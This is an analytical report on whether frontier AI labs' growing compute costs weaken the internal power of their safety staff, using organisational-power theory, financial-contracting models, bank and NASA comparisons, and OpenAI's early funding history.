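# Capital needs and the internal power of safety staff in AI labs

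## What the hypothesis says and what frontier AI now costs

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. All of them depend on compute, the computing capacity they use to train, test and run their models. Compute has become so expensive that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no rich parent company, raise outside money in amounts that few businesses have ever sought.

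The hypothesis is that as a lab's capital needs grow to tens of billions of dollars a year, the people who can raise that money gain power over the safety staff, who can only ask for delay. Suppose a new model is ready to sell, but the employees who tested it want two more months to look into something that worried them. The finance chief has already given investors a revenue forecast that assumes a launch this quarter. If the hypothesis is right, the testers lose such disputes more often as the lab's costs grow.

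Capital intensity is how much an organisation must spend on equipment and other capital, here mostly compute, relative to what it spends on people. Internal power is the ability to get one's way when others in the organisation disagree. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's models. They include alignment researchers, who study how to make a model do what its developers intend, and people who check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Commercial leaders are executives whose standing depends on raising money, selling products or securing compute.

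Many people, including many researchers, belong to neither group, and some senior leaders belong to both. Greg Brockman, for example, was OpenAI's first chief technology officer, and in November 2026, as its president, he was one of the executives who took investors through the quarterly results. For people like him, what matters is which side they took in a given dispute.

### The change in scale

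OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders and other backers pledged $1 billion to it, a large sum for a research group with no product. Brockman has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would cover about a week. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares his forecast with press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025.

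OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss, which excludes some costs, of $10.9 billion, so it spent just over two dollars for each dollar it earned (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). OpenAI relies on investors to cover the shortfall. In early November it reportedly raised $11 billion, about the size of one quarter's adjusted loss, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has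 called an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the "most likely path" given how much capital OpenAI needs, and the company filed confidential paperwork for one in June, according to Fortune (2026, *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'*).

Anthropic, by contrast, had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million in the same quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The two companies' revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. It then went public on 19 November and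 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Why would a company that roughly breaks even want that much more? Mostly because of what it has promised to pay later. Totals for these promises vary a great deal, since people count different things:

- AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) is a market tracker's own tally of signed contracts at face value, including upper limits that a lab may never reach. It is a weak source, but it covers both labs by one method.
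- For Anthropic there is also the company's own total, from the prospectus it filed for its IPO. It takes in leases and deals signed in October, and the payments stretch over roughly two decades, as Rijo explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).
- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up only the seven large infrastructure contracts in the first version of that prospectus.
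- OpenAI has published no prospectus. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared a projection from a private company presentation with the figure OpenAI had given investors in February. Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the later figure includes "infrastructure".
- Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated what OpenAI would really have paid by 2030 if every disclosed deal ran to plan, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

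| Lab | Amount | What it covers | Status and date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $730.4bn | Signed compute contracts, with upper limits | Contracted, November 2026 | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | $856bn | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | Projected by OpenAI, July 2026 | Stan |
| OpenAI | $614bn | Payments up to 2030 under disclosed deals | Projected by Bernstein, November 2026 | 杨 |
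| Anthropic | $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute | Contracted, November 2026 | Rijo |
| Anthropic | $671.5bn | Signed compute contracts, with upper limits | Contracted, November 2026 | AIStockWire |
| Anthropic | $630bn | Seven infrastructure contracts | Contracted, October 2026 | Tully |

None of this money has been spent. Payments come due as data centres open, and Moerdler expects OpenAI's to peak at $184 billion a year in 2031. Some may never come due, because projects are delayed and customers cancel.

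For the hypothesis, the cancellation terms probably matter more than the totals. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, which means that Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the machines, unless the supplier seriously breaches the deal. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. A lab with fixed bills on that scale needs steady revenue to meet them, so when a safety tester asks for two more months, the delay costs more than it would have in 2016. But a lab can keep selling its older models during a delay, and one with $131 billion in the bank can afford to wait. Fixed bills also don't determine who decides whether to delay.

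### Compute against pay at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to put a number on capital intensity. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Dividing one by the other:

$8.945 billion ÷ $3.152 billion ≈ 2.8

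Anthropic spent about $2.80 on compute for every dollar it spent on people. A law firm or a university history department would spend far less on compute than on people.

Much of that pay came as shares, which cost the company no cash. Stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion over the year, so it totaled at least that much, leaving at most about $1.25 billion for the rest of the pay. Compute cost roughly seven times that remainder or more.

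The sum per head is rougher, because the only recent headcount, about 5,300, is for 30 September, three months after the costs end:

$8.945 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $1.7 million per employee in six months, or about $3.4 million a year

Anthropic was hiring quickly, so it had fewer people during those six months than it did in September, and the true figure is higher.

The compute bill includes the cost of serving paying customers, so it overstates what research alone requires. Anthropic's personnel costs also grew nearly sixfold in a year, possibly as fast as its compute bill, so the ratio of compute to personnel costs may not have been rising. But the total amount of money the lab has to find has certainly grown.

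Capital expenditure, the usual accounting measure, would not have captured this spending. Anthropic rents most of its machines, so its capital expenditure in the same half-year was just $482 million, a figure Tully noted with some surprise. This report counts compute as capital whether a lab owns or rents it, because someone has to fund it either way.

### Three separate claims

"Money is taking over the labs" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

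The hypothesis can mean that a lab's need for capital gives investors power over it. They might exercise that power through control rights, which are legal rights to make decisions, such as votes, board seats and vetoes, or without formal rights, by signaling that they will not join the next funding round. But investors can supply money without getting most of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has raised more than $200 billion under a structure that leaves most shareholder votes with its founders and lets a trust choose most directors.

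The hypothesis can mean that executives gain power over researchers. This can happen without pressure from investors. A founder who holds every vote may still leave the big decisions to whoever signs the compute deals, because the research stops without those deals. Conversely, investors could hold half the board seats and use them to protect the researchers, if they invested because of the researchers.

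The hypothesis can also mean that safety staff lose power relative to other researchers, which could happen even while researchers as a whole do very well. If a lab competes hard for the few people who can make its next model better, those people can demand a great deal, and the safety team may have less influence than before even though no executive has acted against it. In a lab where executives dominate everyone, safety staff might not lose relative power, because all the researchers lose power together. Safety staff might even gain from commercial pressure. A bank or a government department may refuse to buy a model without evidence that it is safe, and then the sales team needs the people who produce that evidence.

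A single case can therefore support one claim and count against another. If a lab's need for money rose sharply and its safety staff still blocked a launch that commercial leaders wanted, that is evidence against the claim about safety staff, regardless of what investors gained.

Timing also makes the effect of capital hard to isolate, because capital needs, revenue, headcount and competition all rose at every lab in the same few years. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A company that grows more than fivefold in 21 months will acquire managers, procedures and disappointed early employees even if it needs little capital. Attributing a change to capital therefore requires asking whether growth, a rival's launch or the chief executive's own opinions would have produced the same result.

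### Signs of internal power

Nobody can observe internal power directly, so each case needs the same checks:

1. Share of compute and staff. The share tells more than the amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a safety team whose allocation doubles in a year has lost half its share. It also matters whether the team received the compute or only a promise of it.
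2. Reporting line. A head of safety who answers to the chief executive or to a committee of the board can take a disagreement to the top. One who answers to the head of product has to go through the person they disagree with.
3. Veto over release. Can anyone outside the commercial side stop a launch, and has anyone ever done it? A veto that nobody has used is hard to read. Perhaps nothing alarming ever came up, or perhaps the people who held it knew what using it would cost them.
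4. Freedom to speak. This covers publishing unwelcome findings, going to the board or a regulator, and criticising the lab after leaving it.
5. Who prevailed in a dispute. This is the most direct evidence, since power over people who already agree is invisible. It is also a skewed sample. Outsiders mostly hear about the fights that got out of hand, and a safety team with real influence may get a launch postponed in a quiet meeting that no journalist ever learns of.

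The list leaves out resignations, although they attract the most press coverage, because a departure alone proves little. Like other employees, safety staff may leave because a rival offered more, because they want to found a company, because their shares have made them rich or because they are tired. Raw counts also mislead because they rise with a lab's size. If one employee in ten leaves each year, a lab loses 94 people when it has 940 staff and 530 when it has 5,300, even if it treats them no differently. It is more useful to compare the rate at which safety staff leave with the rate for other researchers at the same lab, though this may still miss safety staff who lost the argument and stayed.

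A departure becomes informative when the person describes a specific dispute and another person or a document confirms the account. It is more informative if the lab then cuts the team's compute or moves the team lower in the hierarchy, though either would be evidence even if nobody had resigned.

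## Why those who supply scarce resources gain power

A treasurer can bring in all of an organisation's money and still have little say in its decisions. Resource dependence, the best-known theory of when money does bring power, holds that power goes to those who supply what an organisation most needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory in their 1978 book, *The External Control of Organizations*, which built on an idea from the sociologist Richard Emerson.

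Emerson's idea, as Davis and Cobb (2009) explain in *Resource Dependence Theory*, was that A has power over B to the degree that A controls something that B values and can't find anywhere else. An office cannot work without electricity, but the power company has no say in how the office is run, because it sells to everyone on the same terms. A resource can also make up a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation would stop functioning without it, a point that Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, takes from the 1978 book. Whether a lab's huge compute bill makes it dependent on whoever pays it therefore depends on how many others could pay.

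Dependence can also be mutual. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from its supplier Fisher Body, while Fisher had hardly any other customer of that size. An investor who wants to put $10 billion into frontier AI has only a few labs to choose from, so the investor needs the lab too.

Pfeffer and Salancik applied the same reasoning inside organisations. Departments that can deal with the organisation's most pressing problem gain power over the others. If new laws threaten a company, its lawyers probably gain influence. If the company worries most about paying for its data centres, the people who raise the money should gain influence.

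The power of those who supply money should therefore shrink once an organisation has built up reserves, because it then depends on them less. But powerful people also use their position to stay in power, by choosing successors who resemble them and steering attention towards the problems they are good at solving. Nienhüser cites Warren Boeker's study of 67 companies over 22 years, which found that poor results made senior managers more likely to lose their jobs, but that powerful managers were better able to keep theirs.

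This makes the theory hard to test. If power shifts when the scarce resource changes, that supports the theory, but if power stays where it was, the theory's supporters can say that the powerful have protected their position. Nienhüser proposes identifying the critical resource and the people who control it before looking at who wins. Nienhüser judges the evidence for the theory to be good overall, though many of the effects are very weak, and researchers have little reason to publish tests that fail to support the theory. Davis and Cobb add that much of the classic evidence on mergers and shared directors comes from comparisons of whole industries, which may reveal little about any single firm.

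### Grants and power at the University of Illinois

Evidence from inside organisations is more useful here, and the best-known example comes from the University of Illinois. In 1974 Pfeffer and Salancik published two papers on the university, using data on 29 departments, from physics to dairy science, and 13 years of budgets. They asked each department head to rate every department's power, meaning its ability to bring decisions closer to what it wanted, on an eight-point scale. They also counted each department's seats on university committees. Departments rated as more powerful tended to have more committee seats, with a correlation of about 0.6 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

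Powerful departments tended to be those that brought in outside money. A department's rated power correlated at 0.72 with its share of restricted funds, which are mostly outside grants and contracts, and at 0.76 with the share of its faculty paid from them. The correlation with undergraduate teaching was only 0.14, even though department heads ranked undergraduates above grants as a contribution to the university. Replaceability may explain why power tracked grants more closely, since undergraduates would presumably have kept coming to Illinois whatever any one department did, while a physics grant came because of the physicists.

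More powerful departments also got a larger share of the university's own general funds, which administrators could move around fairly freely. Pfeffer and Salancik found this even after allowing for workload, national rank and the number of faculty. Workload also affected a department's share, but the more powerful the department was, the less closely its budget followed its workload over the years.

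These are correlations among 29 departments, and a department that was already powerful may have found it easier to win grants. The study's most striking correlation was 0.90, between seats on the university's research board and graduate fellowships, which the heads considered the scarcest and most important resource. That figure needs care because the board made some of those awards. When power was measured by the heads' ratings instead, the correlation was 0.58, and it fell to about 0.25 once the researchers controlled for objective criteria.

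Two studies of university budgets give some evidence that power matters more when resources are scarce. In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Frederick Hills and Thomas Mahoney (1978) compared good and lean years at the University of Minnesota. In the good years, extra money went partly to units with heavy workloads. In the lean years, workload no longer had a clear effect, and the best predictor was whether a unit had an advisory board of outsiders. The effect of having a board was three times as large as in the good years. The study only partly supports the theory, because its two other measures of power, committee seats and matching funds, didn't behave as predicted. In *Power in University Budgeting*, Pfeffer and William Moore (1980) found stronger effects of power at the poorer of two University of California campuses.

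An AI lab whose teams want more chips than it has is closer to Minnesota in its lean years. If the pattern carries over, a written rule for dividing compute will have the least influence when compute is scarcest.

### Coping, centrality and replaceability

Bringing in money is only one way for a department to become powerful. The sociologist Michel Crozier noticed in French tobacco factories that maintenance workers had far more influence than their rank suggested. Machine breakdowns were almost the only unpredictable events in the factories, and only the maintenance workers could fix them.

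*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) argues that a unit has power if it copes with uncertainty for other units, is central to their work and is hard to replace. Centrality covers how many other units rely on the unit and how quickly the organisation's output suffers if the unit stops working. The conditions work together, so a unit that nobody can replace will still have little power if nobody needs what it does.

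The team tested the theory on departments in small breweries and packaging factories, because these all had the same simple structure. Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the results were clear and easy to explain. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, later used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory.

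In an AI lab, fundraisers cope with the uncertainty over whether the lab can pay next year's compute bill. Losing them would hurt OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses, much sooner than Anthropic, which has large reserves. A chief executive whom investors trust personally is hard to replace, but when investors are eager, many competent finance chiefs could raise the money.

Model builders, the researchers and engineers who make the next model better, meet all three conditions, at least if they are among the few whom rivals would pay enormous sums to hire. The fundraisers' power also depends partly on them, because investors are often paying for a share of what these people make next and might withdraw if the best of them left.

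Safety staff are in a weaker position. Under the theory, units gain power by reducing uncertainty for others, but a tester who finds a worrying behavior the week before launch adds to it. Alignment researchers who get a model to follow instructions more reliably are better placed, since customers will pay for that. Safety testing also isn't central by default, because the model would still launch without it, perhaps earlier. And a lab can replace its testers by hiring an outside firm or by skipping the tests, which costs least.

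Safety testers can gain power when customers or regulators insist on evidence of safety. The lab then cannot launch without the testers' work, and that work removes an uncertainty instead of creating one. This can happen even if the testers are no more skilled than before.

### What founders must give up to investors

None of this measures how much power a supplier gets, but economists have a more exact model for one kind of supplier, the outside investor. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published it in 1992, and Goldstein sets out a simplified version in *Financial Contracting*. A founder with no money needs an amount K from an investor. The investor cares only about financial returns. The founder also cares about something else, which economists call a private benefit, although it might be public-spirited, such as not releasing a dangerous model. No contract can list every decision that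 will come up later, so the two sides have to agree in advance on who will make the decisions it leaves out.

Let P be the most that founders can credibly promise investors, on average, while keeping every decision for themselves. If P is at least K, investors will pay and the founders keep control. Otherwise, the founders have to give up some control or go without the money.

Suppose founders need K = $10 billion, and the market for their models is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. The founders will always test their models for longer than investors would like. Even if the founders hand over all the profits, investors receive these amounts:

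| Who decides how long to test | Strong market | Weak market | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders always | $14bn | $4bn | $9bn |
| Founders if strong, investors if weak | $14bn | $8bn | $11bn |
| Investors always | $16bn | $8bn | $12bn |

If the founders always keep control, P is $9 billion, $1 billion short. A promise to hurry if the market is weak would be hard to enforce, because no court could easily tell whether the founders had hurried enough. Nor would it help for the founders to wait for a weak market and then offer to hurry in return for a payment. Since they control the decision, they can charge the full $4 billion that hurrying adds, and investors who anticipate this still expect only $9 billion on average.

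The founders can solve the problem by giving investors control only in a weak market. Investors then expect $11 billion, which is enough. Ordinary debt works similarly, since lenders take control when a company gets into financial trouble. Always giving investors control would also raise the money, but the founders would then lose their longer testing even in a strong market. They couldn't buy it back, because they have no money of their own.

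If the lab needs ten times as much capital, so that K is $100 billion, the founders' choice depends on how the payoffs change. If the payoffs also rise tenfold, P is $90 billion and the founders face the same choice as before. But if investors expect $200 billion in a strong market and $40 billion in a weak one under founder control, P is $120 billion, and the founders can raise the $100 billion and keep control of every decision.

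Optimism has the same effect at the original size. If q is the probability of a strong market, then in billions of dollars:

P = 14q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 10q

This reaches K when q = 0.6. Investors who raise their estimate from 50% to 60% will fund the lab without asking for any control, even though its costs haven't changed. A large K alone therefore doesn't show that founders have lost power, because that depends on the gap between K and P, and P can rise faster than K in a boom.

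A very large K may still hurt founders in ways that this example leaves out. Goldstein assumes that many investors compete, so founders can hold out for the best terms. But very few investors can supply $10 billion, and those few may be able to demand more. Labs also raise money repeatedly, so a founder who gave away no votes in a good year may have to bargain again after a bad one, when K is as large as ever and P has fallen. Cash helps founders in that position. The model in Bolton (2014), *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, predicts that founders may save cash so they can later persuade investors to accept a project the founders care about.

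Bolton recalls that in the first version of the model, founders and investors disagreed about which investments would succeed. Almost all his colleagues advised dropping this assumption, and the model used private benefits instead. The earlier version probably describes many disputes at AI labs better, since a founder and an investor may both want to avoid a disaster but disagree about how likely one is.

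The model does not include a safety team, but it has some support from real contracts. Bolton cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that venture capital deals often separate rights to money from rights to decide, as the model predicts. But Bolton also considers the model too abstract for practical use, partly because private benefits are a vague idea. A later comment with the same title as the original paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result about shifting control holds only under an extra condition.

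### A veto without information

Suppose the founders give their safety team the right to stop a launch. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss has the right to choose among projects and a subordinate proposes one. Each must spend effort to learn which projects are good. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss usually approves the proposal, because their interests overlap enough that it is likely to be better than doing nothing.

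Put a safety team with a veto in the boss's place and a product team in the subordinate's. Say the product team knows what it wants to launch 90% of the time. If the safety team has the compute and time to reach its own judgement on 80% of launches, the product team effectively decides

(1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 18% of them.

If the safety team gets less compute and a shorter testing period, and can judge only 30%, that becomes

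(1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 63%.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and a lab that launches more models at shorter intervals creates a lot of both. This is why a safety team's share of compute matters even when its formal rights, including its veto, haven't changed.

The result depends on the safety team approving what it hasn't been able to check, but the team could refuse instead. If the lab launches nothing without positive evidence of safety, a safety team that can't run its tests can block the launch, so the product team has a strong reason to give it the compute it needs. But if launches go ahead unless someone shows they are dangerous, the same team has no evidence to support an objection. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more to the safety team's power than whether it has a veto.

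### Risk managers at banks and safety engineers at NASA

Banks, like AI labs, employ people to restrain colleagues who are trying to make money. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied just over seventy large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk managers were. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

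Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares lost less on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

That suggests that the standing of risk staff affects what an organisation does, and that pay and rank are reasonable signs of it. But banks choose their own risk managers, so a bank with cautious leaders might both pay its chief risk officer well and avoid bad loans, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to address this, but such methods can rarely rule out that explanation. They also didn't study whether a bank's need for capital weakens its risk managers, which is the question for AI labs.

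The loss of the space shuttle Columbia bears more directly on who pays. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in its *Report*, found that NASA's safety organisation depended for its money on the Shuttle programme, whose decisions it was supposed to check. It also lacked the means to do much analysis of its own. During the flight, safety staff attended the meetings and said little. The engineers who were worried about the foam found that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe. The board recommended an independent technical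 authority, with funding directly from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. (Drug regulators that live partly on industry fees raise a similar question.)

Money was only one of the problems. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as routine because earlier ones had not led to disaster, and NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 target date for a part of the space station. With several causes at work, one accident can't show how much the source of the safety budget mattered. It does show the pattern that Aghion and Tirole would expect, in which people with a formal duty to object lacked the information to do so and needed the cooperation of the programme's managers to get it.

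### Predictions and rival explanations

These theories predict that safety staff lose more often when the lab is short of money relative to its bills, when only a few investors could fill the gap, and when the lab can sell a model without the safety staff's approval. A rise in costs alone need not weaken them. Their position should improve when customers or regulators demand evidence of safety, and after a large fundraising round, unless commercial leaders have entrenched their power by then.

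The kind of dispute should matter too. If capital is the cause, safety staff should lose mainly when caution is expensive, for example when they want to delay a big launch or take chips away from paying customers. If they lose just as often when almost no money is at stake, something else is probably going on. There are four main candidates:

- Competition. A lab may rush because a rival is about to release something better, even if it has years of cash in the bank. This is hard to separate from capital, because falling behind also makes investors less willing to pay. The best cases are labs with secure funding and strong rivals.
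- Leaders' beliefs. A chief executive may overrule the safety team out of a real conviction that the model is safe, or that the world is better off if this lab gets there first. What the same person said and did before the lab needed so much money is useful evidence, as is whether anything changes under a new leader.
- Ordinary growth. In a company of 5,000, most teams have less access to the chief executive than they had in a company of 200. If growth is the cause, other teams that bring in no money should lose influence at about the same rate as safety staff.
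- A sincere view that safety work belongs inside research teams. Leaders may break up a separate safety group because they think its members will have more effect working alongside the people who build the models. From outside this can look the same as a defeat. The way to tell is to check afterwards how many people still work on safety, how much compute they get, and whether any of them can still stop a release.

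## OpenAI, 2015 to 2021: the search for computing money

OpenAI started in 2015 with no investors, no product and few bills. By early 2021 it had taken $1 billion from Microsoft and was negotiating for more. Its founders' private emails from those years are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court papers and OpenAI's published replies. Each side picked messages that helped its case, so the most useful ones are often those that count against their author.

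In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Donors would pay for the research. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give.

Far less arrived. Musk gave $38.2 million between 2016 and 2020, according to trial documents cited in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Altman testified that Musk supplied 28% of the nonprofit's funding, as California Insider reported, which implies a total of

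$38.2 million ÷ 0.28 ≈ $136 million.

That fits OpenAI's statement in a blog post, reported by Fortune (2024), that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

At first this hardly mattered, because cloud companies were selling compute at steep discounts. In 2016 Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same price, but wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Altman disliked them too. Within four days Microsoft dropped the condition and agreed that either side could leave at any time. Resource dependence theory predicts that outcome, since OpenAI needed little and had another supplier.

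### The 2017 estimate

In June 2017 Sutskever, the co-founder who led much of the research, explained to Musk why this would not last. A big cluster of machines had once let a lab run more experiments, but it couldn't make a single large experiment much faster. Engineers had now learned to link hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to run a single experiment, so a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large to compete.

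A month later Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The machines would cost up to $12 million, and running them for the first year would cost $5–6 million. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

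Even with that increase, compute would have cost OpenAI roughly as much as pay, compared with 2.8 times as much at Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI had 55 staff, and in 2016 Brockman was offering new hires about $300,000 a year including bonus, which would come to $16.5 million a year for 55 people.

Donated compute wasn't enough even for that. Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. GeekWire quotes a Microsoft executive calling the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead.

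Still, OpenAI was not running out of money. In private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that it would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit company, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth. The founders changed its legal form because of costs they expected in the future, and they had time to argue about the terms.

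### Who would control a for-profit

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that OpenAI might have outgrown the nonprofit form, but they disagreed about who should control it. In September Musk proposed a company in which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, with his influence falling to about a quarter as the board grew to 16. He also wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. Altman testified that Musk at one point suggested 90%. According to California Insider, Musk says he proposed an initial majority that would shrink as others invested.

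On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They feared that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his intentions at the time. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. Musk ended the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

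This resembles the choice in Aghion and Bolton's model, where founders must give up some control or go without the money. Sutskever and Brockman went without, partly for safety reasons. But they were founders who ran the technical work, and Musk could not easily have built the lab without them.

The founders then looked for money elsewhere, and in January 2018 they planned an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which OpenAI says was meant to raise $10 billion. Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" and said he would consult all the staff. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and the other founders had also become less enthusiastic about it. The safety staff clearly had access to Altman, but because Musk also opposed the plan, their objection may not have affected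 the outcome.

Another proposal was to get rival governments to fund OpenAI by making each afraid of being left out. The *New Yorker* journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in a 2026 investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it, though Farrow and Marantz found that executives had discussed it with at least one potential donor.

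At the end of January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested that Tesla's sales could fund the lab. He also warned that outside investors in a for-profit OpenAI "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Musk backed the Tesla plan, but his co-founders didn't want it, and he left the board in February. OpenAI said at the time that he left because of a possible conflict of interest with Tesla, according to Fortune (2019). In December 2018, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

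### The capped-profit company

Altman's alternative was to sell stakes with a maximum return. In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If that stake returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion.

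OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In an email that GeekWire found among the exhibits, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap her company got in 2019 was "terribly constraining", noting that it was larger than 90% of public companies.

The cap limited only what investors could earn. On paper, other rules let OpenAI raise capital without giving investors control. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and only a minority of directors could own stakes in it. Those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their returns.

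One director, Holden Karnofsky, seems to have opposed the change. Farrow and Marantz report that, according to notes from the time, he thought the deal undervalued the nonprofit and voted against it, but that the minutes list an abstention. OpenAI told them that several employees remember him abstaining.

OpenAI gave compute as the main reason for the new structure, but it also wanted to offer employees shares. Brockman had told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. Some of the pressure to create a for-profit therefore came from the pay rivals offered researchers.

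Altman became chief executive of the new company and Brockman its chairman. Resource dependence would predict this, because Altman had worked out the funding structure, tested it with investors and started negotiating with Microsoft. But he had wanted the title in 2017, before he had raised any of this money, so personal ambition explains his appointment about as well. He also told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to, which Brockman describes as an informal and altruistic offer. It gave the two technical founders some influence over the main fundraiser, but no legal right to make him resign.

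### What Microsoft received

In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build computing systems with it. Microsoft became the lab's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also told Fortune (2019) that it could refuse to license any technology if licensing it went against its mission.

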